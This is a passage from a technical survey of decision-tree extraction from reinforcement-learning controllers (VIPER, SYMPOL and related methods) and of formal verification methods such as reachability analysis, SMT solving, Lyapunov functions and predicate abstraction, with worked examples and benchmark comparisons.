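where $J$ is now the negative of the expected return and $\tilde O(1)$ hides a constant and logarithmic factors. The $u$ has gone, but part of it survives inside $\varepsilon$, which now weights each error by the cost of the worst action in that state. Suppose a student disagrees with the teacher in 1% of the states in a 200-step cart-pole run. DAgger's term $uT\varepsilon$ can be as large as $200\times200\times0.01=400$, which is useless because the whole run is worth only 200. VIPER's term is 0 if all the disagreements are in harmless states. If they are all in states with a weight of 146, it is 292 and just as useless. The improved bound therefore rewards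 a student for being accurate where accuracy matters.

Bastani and colleagues give a small example in which the student that agrees with the teacher more often performs worse. The agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. The teacher walks to the left end and then takes the action "down", which earns a reward of $T$. The right end has a slightly smaller reward, $T-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Let each half of the corridor be 99 steps long, which makes $T=300$ in their construction, and let $\alpha=0.5$.

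A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher 99 times but fails to go down at the end and earns no reward. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher at every step of its walk but earns a reward of 299.5. Counting disagreements favours the student that goes left. VIPER's loss favours the student that goes right, with a total of 0.5 compared with 300 for the student that goes left.

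The theorem doesn't strictly apply to decision trees because it requires a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley for the learning algorithm to descend into, and the loss for trees is not convex. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that VIPER is a heuristic for this reason. The theorem also requires a number of rounds proportional to $T^2$ times the square of the largest loss. For a 200-step task in which one mistake can lose all the reward, that is over a billion rounds, ignoring constant factors. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds for Pong. The bound therefore explains why the weighting is sensible, but confidence in any particular tree has to come from testing or verifying it.

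### Tree sizes and later comparisons

In Atari Pong, a player's score runs from −21 to 21. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees of various depths and looked for the smallest one that reached a given score. To break even, VIPER needed 31 nodes and DAgger needed 127. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger 3,459. For a perfect 21, which matched the network's score, VIPER needed 769 and DAgger 7,967. DAgger's larger tree also took more than ten times as long to check for robustness. Removing the last few mistakes, to go from 20 to 21, made VIPER's tree six times as large.

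Other tasks needed trees of very different sizes. A tree with three nodes, one test and two leaves, was enough for a perfect score in a version of cart-pole where the cart also has to move right. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

Later comparisons are less favourable to VIPER. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) compared it with a simpler DAgger-style method at equal depth. With a limit of eight tests per path, VIPER's trees averaged 480 out of 500 on cart-pole and the simpler method's averaged 476. On Lunar Lander, where higher is better, VIPER scored −169 and the simpler method −150. The two performed almost identically on five grid-world tasks. These results suggest that the weighting helps much less on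 some tasks than it did on Pong. They don't contradict the Pong result, since Bastani and colleagues compared tree sizes at equal scores on a different game.

VIPER's scores also vary widely between papers. *DiPRL* (2026) reports that VIPER scores 164 on Lunar Lander, compared with 283 for its teacher. On DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door, *DiPRL* reports a score of 0.55 for VIPER, while Marton and colleagues report 0.96. A single published score for an extraction method is therefore weak evidence of how the method will perform with a different teacher, size limit or implementation.

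*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MoËT, which combines several trees, beat VIPER on both fidelity and reward. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) tries to improve on VIPER by changing the tree fitting instead of the sampling. VIPER's resampling gives a state the same weight whichever wrong action the tree chooses. If the teacher brakes gently, braking hard may reduce the expected return by 1 and accelerating by 100, but VIPER gives both errors a weight of 100. Li and colleagues add up the actual loss $V(s)-Q(s,a)$ for every action at each leaf and choose tests that keep the total low.

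Li and colleagues' method needs only the teacher's recordings, which is useful if running an unfinished student would be dangerous or slow. But it assumes that the student will visit much the same states as the teacher. They acknowledge that this assumption is reasonable only for large trees, so for smaller ones they add a penalty for each disagreement with the teacher.

### Training a tree directly

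All these methods train a network and then replace it with something else. SYMPOL, a method by Marton and colleagues, avoids this replacement by training the tree itself with reinforcement learning. The usual way of training a network is hard to apply to a tree because it relies on gradients, which measure how the result changes when a weight changes slightly. If the threshold in a test such as "$\theta\le0.01$" moves slightly, usually no decision changes, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement.

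SYMPOL writes each test as a rounded smooth function,

$$\text{round}\!\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-\tau)}}\right),$$

where $x$ is the variable and $\tau$ the threshold. The result is 1 if $x$ is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. When the tree chooses an action, the rounding is in force, so the controller is an ordinary decision tree at every moment of training. When the program computes gradients, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth function underneath. The choice of variable for each test works in a similar way.

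Training such a tree is unstable because changing the test at the top can reroute every state below it. Marton and colleagues therefore gradually increase the amount of experience they collect before each update, up to 128 times the initial amount. A separate neural network estimates the value of states during training but does not choose actions. The trees start with 255 nodes, and removing redundant branches leaves an average of about 50 on the five control tasks. Extracted trees with a depth limit of eight had about 290 nodes.

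These are the average returns over 25 test episodes (higher is better). Marton and colleagues did not run VIPER on the two tasks with continuous actions.

| Task | SYMPOL | VIPER, depth 8 | DAgger-style tree, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 480 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −169 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain car, continuous force | 94 | – | 96 | 95 |
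| Pendulum | −323 | – | −854 | −191 |

SYMPOL is clearly better than extraction on Pendulum and Lunar Lander, and about equal on Acrobot and mountain car. On Lunar Lander all the trees are far worse than the network. Networks with equal scores can also yield trees of very different quality. When Marton and colleagues trained the networks with a different algorithm, A2C, the cart-pole network still scored a perfect 500, but the score of the depth-8 tree extracted from it fell from 476 to 223.

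With direct training, the tree that people read is also the controller that earned the reward. In one grid world, SYMPOL's tree reached the goal every time, but its tests showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava. None of the tests checked for the goal. Marton and colleagues predicted from the tree that the agent would get stuck if they moved the goal and the lava, and it did. After they retrained it with random positions, it solved the new versions too. Networks trained on the original task failed in the same way, but this would have been hard to see from their weights.

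Extraction works better when the tree is allowed to be larger. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves from ten trained agents. Seven trees scored close to their teachers, and the Lunar Lander tree scored 233 against its teacher's 149. The two trees that failed were for simulated robots with many joints. The half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 against its teacher's 8,898, and the tree for a two-legged walker scored 1,815 against 3,917. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree kept 96% of its teacher's reward, but it was nearly five times as large and its teacher was weaker.

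Ringer and Tokic then removed branches step by step and measured the return after each cut. On the version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions, one tree with 32 leaves still averaged 206, though its score varied widely between episodes. SYMPOL's Lunar Lander trees were about as small and averaged −57 on the standard version. These scores are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the extraction method that Ringer and Tokic adopted can use linear tests. Still, some of the weakness that Marton and colleagues found in extraction may come from imposing a tight depth limit at the start instead of growing a large tree and cutting it back.

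### Newer methods and the choice of aim

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 lie between extraction and direct training. A common approach is to train a "soft" tree or program, which blends the outputs of all its branches, and then convert the blend into firm decisions. The conversion can hurt performance as much as a bad extraction. In Marton and colleagues' tests, the score of soft trees on cart-pole fell from 500 to 128 after conversion. *DiPRL* reports a similar drop for an earlier method on DoorKey, from 0.63 to 0.32. Its own method gradually pushes the blend towards a single program during training, so little is left to convert.

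*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) addresses the instability of soft trees by adding tests one at a time. Given enough tests, these lopsided trees came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees with the same number of tests. *SPOT* (2025) argues for optimising the tree directly for return, without a teacher. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts if-then rules with linear tests from teacher networks whose actions are continuous, such as the force on a car.

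Other methods extract rules that do not form a tree, and these rules can also leave some states uncovered. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) turns written explanations of an agent's behaviour into rules and weights each rule by how often its condition and action occur together. Some states match no rule because the method dropped them as rare cases or because the recordings never included them. A fallback function then has to pick the action.

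*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) recovers rules in the logic-programming language Prolog from a frozen network and then edits them. It keeps an edit only if it increases the return in evaluation, so the rules can differ from the network where the network was wrong. This deliberately lowers fidelity, which raises the question of whether extraction should aim to reproduce the network or improve on it.

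Zhou argued in 2004 that the field had confused two aims, fidelity to the network and accuracy. When the network gives a wrong answer, a rule can either copy the mistake, which preserves fidelity, or correct it, which improves accuracy. Zhou therefore recommended ignoring fidelity if the goal is a good set of rules to use. If the goal is to understand the network, it shouldn't matter whether the rules are more accurate than it is.

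For controllers, the aim of extraction depends on whether engineers will install the tree or the network. A tree that lands more safely than the network it was extracted from is welcome as a replacement but misleading as a description, because it doesn't reproduce the network's crashes.

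## How is a rule set proved safe?

Consider a system with a single variable, a position $x$, and a controller with a single test: if $x\le 0$, move by +0.3, and otherwise move by −0.3. A run may start anywhere in the interval [−0.2, 0.5], and a position is safe if $|x|\le 0.6$. There are infinitely many starting positions, but four steps are enough to prove that no run ever becomes unsafe:

1. Split the starting interval at the rule boundary. The controller moves right from [−0.2, 0] and left from (0, 0.5], where the round bracket means that 0 itself is excluded.
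2. Move each piece. The first becomes [0.1, 0.3] and the second becomes (−0.3, 0.2].
3. Enclose both pieces in the interval [−0.3, 0.3]. It lies within the safe range, so every run is safe after one step.
4. Do the same again from [−0.3, 0.3]. The left part, [−0.3, 0], moves to [0, 0.3], and the right part, (0, 0.3], moves to (−0.3, 0]. Both lie inside [−0.3, 0.3].

A run that has entered [−0.3, 0.3] can therefore never leave it. A set with this property is called an inductive invariant, and a calculation about two steps is enough to prove that the run stays inside it for all time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test to certify a controller for an unlimited horizon. Its verifier can stop as soon as the boxes for the next step all lie inside the boxes for the current one.

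The split in the first step is needed to avoid a false alarm. Without it, the verifier would combine the full range of positions, −0.2 to 0.5, with the full range of moves, −0.3 to 0.3, and would have to allow for any next position from −0.5 to 0.8.

The proof also assumes that each move is exactly 0.3, but we can relax this by making the sets larger. If a disturbance changes every move by up to 0.1, the interval [−0.4, 0.4] maps into itself, and the system is still safe. The same argument works for disturbances of up to 0.3, at which point the invariant fills the whole safe range.

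### Asking a solver for a failing run

One way to automate such a proof is to write down what a failing run would look like and have a solver search for one. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes arithmetic conditions joined by AND, OR and NOT. It either finds values that satisfy them or proves that there are none, although on hard problems it may run out of time first. For one step of the example, the conditions are

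$$-0.2\le x_0\le 0.5,$$
$$(x_0\le 0\wedge x_1=x_0+0.3)\;\vee\;(x_0>0\wedge x_1=x_0-0.3),$$
$$|x_1|>0.6.$$

No numbers satisfy all three conditions, so no run fails at the first step. A proof for $n$ steps needs $n$ copies of the middle condition. To prove safety for all time, one can instead show that no position in [−0.3, 0.3] has a successor outside that interval, which needs only one copy.

Bastani and colleagues used the solver Z3 in this second way for their toy version of Pong. The state consists of five numbers: the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the paddle's position. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom of the screen where the paddle is not. They chose the invariant that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. The screen is 20 units high and they assume the ball moves vertically by at least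 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to go down and come back. Without a minimum vertical speed, the ball could take any number of steps to return, so no fixed number of copies would be enough.

The method works well here because everything is piecewise linear. The ball travels in straight lines, a bounce reverses one component of its velocity, and each leaf of the tree moves the paddle in a fixed way. The state space therefore divides into regions $S_1,\dots,S_k$, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one:

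$$\bigvee_{i=1}^{k}\left(s_{t-1}\in S_i\;\wedge\; s_t=B_i\,s_{t-1}\right).$$

The full formula contains this condition for each of the 40 steps. Z3 found the run described earlier, in which the 31-node tree misses the ball. This happens when the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates. After a small correction to the tree, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

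The cart-pole proof in the same paper is much weaker. The tree had three nodes, and the specification was that the pole never leans too far while the cart moves right. Bastani and colleagues had no invariant for this system, so they unrolled the formula for ten steps. They also replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation, $s_{t+1}\approx As_t+Ba_t$, which is close to the original when the pole is nearly upright. Z3 proved the result in 1.5 seconds.

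At the benchmark's usual rate, ten steps last 0.2 seconds. The proof rules out some bad controllers, such as one that always pushes right, which tips an upright, motionless pole past 12° on the ninth step. But a controller that passes can still drop the pole soon after the tenth step. The proof also applies only to the linear approximation, because Bastani and colleagues did not bound its error. They suggest doing so in future work by enclosing the true equations between piecewise linear upper and lower limits.

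Unrolling the whole run in one formula lets the solver track exact relations between states at different steps, so it never combines a position from one run with a velocity from another. This makes the analysis precise, but the formula is large. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares this "one-shot" approach with computing reachable sets over a few steps at a time. The second approach is often more tractable because each formula contains only a few copies of the controller, but errors in the sets carry over from one stage to the next.

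### Propagating boxes through the leaves

The verifier in VESPA, which König and colleagues published in November 2026, computes reachable sets one step at a time without a solver. It follows the same procedure as the worked example, with boxes in place of intervals. At each step, the verifier

1. cuts every box along the boundaries of the tree's leaves, so that each piece has a single action;
2. applies the equations of motion to each piece and encloses the result in a new box;
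3. discards duplicates, and any box that lies inside another with the same action;
4. checks whether any remaining box extends beyond the safe set.

If $R_j$ is the region of leaf $j$, $a_j$ its action and $\hat f$ the enclosed version of the environment model, the first three operations are

$$\mathcal S_{i+1}=\text{Reduce}\Big(\bigcup_{b\in\mathcal S_i}\bigcup_{j}\big\{\hat f(b\cap R_j,\,a_j)\big\}\Big).$$

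A single-variable test cuts a box into two boxes, so the cuts are exact. All the over-approximation comes from $\hat f$, which uses interval arithmetic to compute the limits of a result from the limits of its inputs. For example, if $v$ is between −1 and 2, then $0.02v$ is between −0.02 and 0.04.

For a reachability specification, such as the one for mountain car, the verifier sets aside each box that lies entirely inside the goal and continues with the rest. It has proved the controller correct if no boxes are left at the horizon.

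This approach requires a known next-state function that interval arithmetic can enclose, but the function doesn't have to be linear. König and colleagues also assume that the environment is deterministic, although bounded uncertainty can be included as a disturbance, as in the worked example.

Boxes are poor at representing relations between variables. The states that the coasting cart from earlier can reach in one step, for example, form a slanted parallelogram, and any box around it includes extra states. A zonotope avoids this. It consists of a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point that can be reached from the centre by adding each generator multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. For the coasting cart the centre is (0, 0) and the generators after one step are

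$$(0.05,\;0)\quad\text{and}\quad(0.001,\;0.05).$$

A velocity of −0.05 requires multiplying the second generator by −1, which also shifts the position by −0.001. The position is then at most 0.049, so the zonotope correctly excludes the state with position 0.051 and velocity −0.05.

Linear equations turn a zonotope into another zonotope exactly. But cutting a zonotope at a threshold usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope, so the verifier has to enclose that shape in a larger zonotope. Boxes therefore suit systems in which the controller often switches actions, and zonotopes suit systems whose variables are strongly linked. König and colleagues used boxes for cart-pole and zonotopes for mountain car, where they also divided the range of starting positions into 16,384 intervals and verified each separately.

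In a sample of 18,581 boxes from cart-pole verifications, the median excess over the exact result was at most 0.02% of its width in each dimension. But if this small excess extends a box across a rule boundary, the verifier creates a new piece with a different action, and that piece may move somewhere no real run goes.

In another test, König and colleagues took the part of the starting set that led to the first violation and split it into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes stayed safe for longer than the original part, so the reported number of safe steps is often too low. The effect was small for mountain car, where 2,698 of the 2,737 starting intervals without a proof contained an actual run that missed the goal.

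### Six trees with high returns

König and colleagues then tested whether a high return predicts safety. They chose six cart-pole trees, three extracted with VIPER and three trained directly with SYMPOL. Each tree averaged a return of at least 490 out of 500 over 30 episodes. They used the 200-step specification described earlier, which covers exactly the same conditions on the pole and the cart as the reward.

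The verifier did not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and it proved one safe for only 27. It proved all six safe for ten steps, the horizon Bastani and colleagues used in their proof, so that horizon was too short to distinguish them.

The verifier ran out of memory on some of the six trees, and any violation it reported could be a false alarm. König and colleagues therefore also searched for real failures by running the trees from 100 million sampled starts. Two of the six failed before step 200. One of them, the depth-10 VIPER tree mentioned earlier, failed from only 12 of the starts.

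The search was more conclusive for VIPER as a whole. König and colleagues had extracted 21 VIPER trees of various sizes, and 20 of them failed from at least one sampled start. The depth-10 tree is therefore unusual mainly in how rarely it fails. Ranking the six trees by average return also did not match their ranking by how long the verifier could prove them safe.

König and colleagues then retrained trees on the violations the verifier found. This increased the number of steps they could prove safe, but no cart-pole tree reached 200 steps. The verifier's memory was the limit in 40 of the 48 retraining runs.

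### Safety between control steps

A proof that checks the state only when the controller acts can miss violations in between. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a quadrotor drone that has to stay inside a corridor. The drone could leave the corridor and return between two control steps, even though it is inside at every step.

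Whether a stepwise proof is enough depends on the model. The cart-pole benchmark advances in steps of 0.02 seconds, so a stepwise proof covers everything that can happen in the simulator. A physical cart moves continuously, and its equations of motion give rates of change rather than next states.

Schilling and colleagues' verifier works with these rates directly. For each control period, it computes one set that encloses every state the system passes through and another that encloses the states at the end. It checks whether the first set overlaps the unsafe region, then splits the second at the rule boundaries and continues from the pieces. Kresse and colleagues also check the states between control steps and call the set that encloses them a tube.

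Schilling and colleagues represent the sets with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error, such as $x^2-x+1$ with an error between −0.5 and 0.5. Since the polynomial can include time as a variable, one Taylor model provides both sets. When a set straddles a rule boundary, the verifier replaces it with a box and cuts the box. This step is the main source of error.

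The most striking result is for cart-pole. The tree, extracted with VIPER and pruned by hand, has two tests:

```
θ ≤ −0.014?
   yes: push left
   no:  ω ≤ −0.201?
           yes: push left
           no:  push right
```

The verifier proved in under a minute on a laptop that the angle never exceeds 0.06 radians (about 3.4°). The proof holds for all time because the verifier eventually found no new combinations of angle and angular velocity.

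The specifications differ, so this result is not directly comparable with König and colleagues', although it looks far better. The invariant covers only $\theta$ and $\omega$. That is enough to prove that the pole stays up, because on a frictionless track the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or velocity, and the tree tests neither. But the proof does not show that the cart stays on the track. König and colleagues required proof that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the track, for trees whose longest paths have at least seven tests.

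In the environment model printed in Schilling and colleagues' appendix, a full push gives an upright pole an angular acceleration of about 8.1 radians per second squared, compared with 14.6 in Anderson's equations. Unless the appendix contains a misprint, the proof is about a pole that responds more slowly than the benchmark's.

The quadrotor has six state variables, and its tree has 177 nodes. Schilling and colleagues proved that the quadrotor stays inside the corridor and reaches its end within 30 control periods. They could not verify a cart-pole controller that has to swing the pole up from a hanging position.

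The method assumes that the equations are known and don't change over time, and that the controller acts at exactly regular intervals. The proof wouldn't cover a delayed or missed action.

### Lyapunov functions and stability

An inductive invariant proves that a run stays inside a set, but not that it settles. In the worked example, a run that starts at 0.1 alternates between 0.1 and −0.2 forever. The run is always safe, but the system is not stable.

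The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and decreasing along every run. No such function exists for the worked example, because its value would have to fall as the position moves from 0.1 to −0.2 and fall again on the way back. If we replace the rule with the formula "move by $-0.5x$", the position halves at every step and $V(x)=x^2$ falls to a quarter of its previous value, which proves that every run converges to 0.

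In continuous time, the conditions on $V$ for a closed loop $\dot s=f_\pi(s)$ with its target at 0 are

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(s)>0,\qquad \nabla V(s)\cdot f_\pi(s)<0\qquad\text{for } s\ne0.$$

The last condition means that $V$ decreases as the system moves. If the conditions hold throughout a region $\{s: V(s)\le\rho\}$, every run that starts in the region stays there and converges to the target. A run could leave only if $V$ increased.

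Bastani and colleagues looked for functions of the form $V(s)=s^TPs$, where $P$ is a matrix. They used sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. For example, $x^2-2xy+2y^2$ equals $(x-y)^2+y^2$, so it cannot be negative. An optimiser searches for a $P$ and the largest $\rho$ that allow such a rewriting.

The method needs a smooth closed loop near the target, so it cannot verify a tree that switches between full pushes. Bastani and colleagues instead used a tree with linear formulas at its leaves. Neither their network nor the tree copied from it was stable, so they extracted this tree from a conventional controller computed from the equations of motion. In 3.9 seconds, the optimiser found a region that includes every state whose four coordinates are all within 0.03 of zero. The benchmark's starting coordinates can be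 up to 0.05 from zero, so this box covers only about 13% of the starting states by volume, although the region may extend beyond the box. A method that checked small cells one by one had covered only $10^{-15}$ of the region's volume after more than ten minutes.

This proof only works for polynomial dynamics, but the cart-pole equations contain sines and cosines. Bastani and colleagues replaced them with a degree-5 polynomial approximation, again without bounding the error.

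The calculation also considers only the leaf that contains the target. Bastani and colleagues take the part of the stable region inside this leaf as the result for the whole tree. Strictly speaking, this is not sufficient, because a run could cross into another leaf, where a different formula applies, while $V$ is still falling. Choosing $\rho$ small enough for the whole region to fit inside the leaf would fix this.

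For safety alone, a barrier certificate, such as the one Zhu and colleagues found for the pendulum, is enough. It does not have to decrease everywhere, so it can exist for controllers that never settle.

### Predicate abstraction

Another way to prove safety for all time is to reduce the infinite state space to a finite graph. In predicate abstraction, the verifier chooses a few true-or-false statements about the state, called predicates, and groups states for which the same predicates are true. It draws an arrow from group A to group B if the controller takes at least one state in A to a state in B. If no path of arrows leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the system is safe for any number of steps, because every run follows a path in the graph.

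For the worked example, the predicates $x\le0$ and $|x|\le0.6$ are enough to prove safety. The safe states form two groups, [−0.6, 0] and (0, 0.6]. The first moves to [−0.3, 0.3] and the second to (−0.3, 0.3], so each group has arrows to itself and to the other, but none to an unsafe group.

The graph can contain paths that no run follows. Suppose the safe range is only $|x|\le0.25$ and every run starts in [0.1, 0.12]. Real runs alternate between [0.1, 0.12] and [−0.2, −0.18], so they are safe. But the group [−0.25, 0] also contains −0.01, which moves to 0.29, so the graph has a path to an unsafe state.

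The verifier checks whether a real run corresponds to the path. If none does, it adds predicates that rule the path out and builds the graph again. Here, extra thresholds at −0.18, 0.05 and 0.12 are enough, because [0.05, 0.12] and [−0.25, −0.18] then form groups that lead only to each other. This procedure is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It ends when the verifier finds a proof or a real failure, or when it runs out of time or memory.

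*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) points out that each solver query concerns only one arrow, so the formula contains only one copy of the controller, which is an advantage over unrolling a run. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to tree ensembles, in which each tree scores every action and the controller takes the action with the highest total.

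Jain and colleagues used Veritas, a solver designed for tree ensembles, for each possible arrow. Veritas accepts only limits on single variables, but the predicates and the environment model also contain linear relations such as $y-x=3$. They therefore encoded each relation as additional trees that give an action a large penalty wherever the relation is false. Veritas was at least ten times as fast as the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest problems.

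The environment model in this work is a list of operations. Each operation has a condition for when it applies, and gives each variable either a linear update or a range of possible new values. All variables must be bounded. The ranges make it possible to include systems whose exact behaviour is too complicated to model. Turtlebot, one of the test cases, is a small robot that senses obstacles with a laser scanner. When the robot moves, its distance readings change in a nonlinear way, so Jain and colleagues allow a range of readings that includes the true ones. A safety proof for this model also applies to the more exact one, but a reported collision may be a false alarm.

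The verification task was to determine whether the robot could ever drive into a wall that starts $K$ steps ahead. For controllers based on one safe network, the verification time did not grow with $K$, because the method found the same short argument for safety at every distance. A step-by-step method would have to work through every additional step.

The ranges show which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to models with probabilities.

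### Why the cost grows

More state variables make all these methods harder to use. If a verifier cuts each variable's range into ten parts, four variables give 10,000 boxes and ten give 10 billion. Boxes that follow the reachable states can avoid most of this space, but each additional variable still adds a source of error and more rule boundaries to cross.

If a tree has $\ell$ leaves, one step can cut a set into up to $\ell$ pieces, so a horizon of $n$ steps can produce up to $\ell^n$. With eight leaves and ten steps, that is more than a billion. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of times a set straddles a boundary matters more in practice than the number of leaves. A set that lies inside one leaf isn't cut, and a set spread over several leaves doesn't have to be cut if they all have the same action.

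Errors enlarge the sets, and larger sets cross more boundaries, so they split into more pieces. This makes cart-pole hard to verify even though it has only four variables, because a good controller switches between pushing left and right every few steps.

Verifiers can save memory by merging boxes, as Kresse and colleagues do when several fall in the same cell of the controller. The merged box may include unreachable states that the original boxes left out, so merging can lose precision. König and colleagues never merge boxes, which keeps their sets more precise, but their verifier runs out of memory sooner. Splitting the starting set creates more sets to check, but each is small enough to cross most boundaries without being split again.

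Tree ensembles are harder still because the action depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) compares Jain and colleagues' method with a newer one on the same controllers. The newer method stores a set of states as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes/no questions about the bits of the state. It repeatedly adds the states reachable in one more step, stopping when it finds an unsafe state or no new states. It works only for variables with finitely many values.

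The table shows some of the times for Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The last column is for the variant that computes the controller's choices only for the states reached so far.

| Blocks | Trees | Maximum depth | Predicate abstraction | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 4 s | 2 s |
| 6 | 5 | 15 | 19 s | 8 s |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 2,118 s | 12 s |
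| 6 | 20 | 8 | 3,153 s | 138 s |
| 8 | 30 | 8 | 12,140 s | 1,459 s |
| 8 | 30 | 15 | no result | no result |

Another variant of Schubert and Höller's method verified the last controller in 72 minutes. No method could determine whether a different eight-block controller, with 20 trees, is safe. The most any method showed was that no run of up to 28 steps is unsafe.

Better algorithms can't make verification easy in every case. Schilling and colleagues proved that verifying a decision tree over a limited horizon is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known methods for these can take exponential time. Over an unlimited horizon, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case.

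Both results hold even if the environment only adds the chosen action to the state, as in the worked example. With three variables, such a system can imitate a simple computer. Two variables are counters, and the third records which instruction comes next. The tree reads the instruction, checks whether a counter is zero, and adds or subtracts 1. A verifier that could always decide whether the system ever reaches a given set of states could also decide whether any computer program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

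## Does a proof about the rules hold for the network?

Engineers may want to keep a network because it performs better than the rules extracted from it, and use the rules only to prove that the network is safe. This works only if the property they prove for the rules also holds for the network, which high fidelity does not guarantee.

### What 97.9% agreement means over a whole run

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, published in June 2026, Farooq and Iqbal report that their decision trees agree with the networks of a drone team in 97.9% of test cases. A run lasts up to 200 steps. If each step had an independent 97.9% chance of agreement, a tree and its network would agree throughout a full run with probability

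$$0.979^{200}\approx 0.014,$$

or about 1.4%. On average they would disagree about four times per run.

This figure doesn't show whether the network is safe. Disagreements usually cluster in certain kinds of state, so many runs may have none and a few may have dozens. Many disagreements may be harmless, such as those over which way to push when a pole is upright and still. But a single disagreement in the wrong state can cause a crash that the verified tree would have avoided.

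The tree can also have faults of its own, such as the missed ball that Bastani and colleagues found in toy Pong, and the network may have faults that the tree lacks.

A simple argument gives a worst-case bound. Start both controllers in the same state and expose them to the same random events. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement. If they disagree with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, the chance of any disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$, so the probabilities of a bad outcome satisfy

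$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+H\varepsilon.$$

Farooq and Iqbal state this bound and acknowledge that it is useless for their drones. Its last term is $200\times0.021=4.2$, and a probability cannot exceed 1. They also report fidelity as an average per drone, so for a team of five the term should be $5\times4.2=21$.

Suppose the tree causes a collision in 0.3% of runs and we want to prove a limit of 1% for the network. Then $H\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.007, which requires a fidelity of 99.9965% even if only one drone can disagree. To support that figure with 95% confidence, we would need about 86,000 independent test states with no disagreements. Farooq and Iqbal tested 20,000 states and found disagreements in about 2% of them.

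### Installing the rules

Installing the tree in place of the network avoids the question of whether the two match, but usually performs somewhat worse. Zhu and colleagues compared verified programs running alone with networks that used the same programs as a safety backup. In all 15 test systems, the program alone took longer to reach a steady state. It took 3% longer for an electric motor and 3.5 times as long for a simulated self-driving car.

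A tree can also meet its specification in an undesirable way. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree extracted from a network whose output force varies smoothly. The tree succeeded in all 50 test runs of 1,000 steps, but it switched rapidly between extreme forces. On a real machine, such switching could wear out the motor, so the specification has to limit it if it matters.

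Another option is to install the network with its inputs rounded. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried this on a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The system's designers had first computed a large table of rules, then trained neural networks to reproduce it in a thousandth of the space.

Bak and Tran round the state to the nearest point on a grid before passing it to the networks. The controller then behaves like a large lookup table, and a verifier can find its action in a grid cell by running the network once. Bak and Tran proved in about 32 minutes that the rounded system is safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, assuming perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies straight. The proof doesn't cover the networks without rounding, as they point out, but engineers could install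 the rounding step along with the networks. Bak and Tran expect rounding to reduce performance slightly.

### Converting the network exactly

Some networks can be converted into a tree that chooses the same action as the network in every state. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) describes how to construct such a tree for networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network scores each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score.

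Their example has two inputs, one hidden unit and three actions. The hidden unit outputs $z=\max(x_1,0)$, and the three scores are 0.001, 0 and $z$. If $x_1\le0$, then $z=0$ and action 1 has the highest score. If $x_1>0$, then $z=x_1$, and action 3 takes over once $x_1$ exceeds 0.001. Two tests reproduce the whole network:

```
x₁ ≤ 0?
   yes: action 1
   no:  x₁ ≤ 0.001?
           yes: action 1
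           no:  action 3
```

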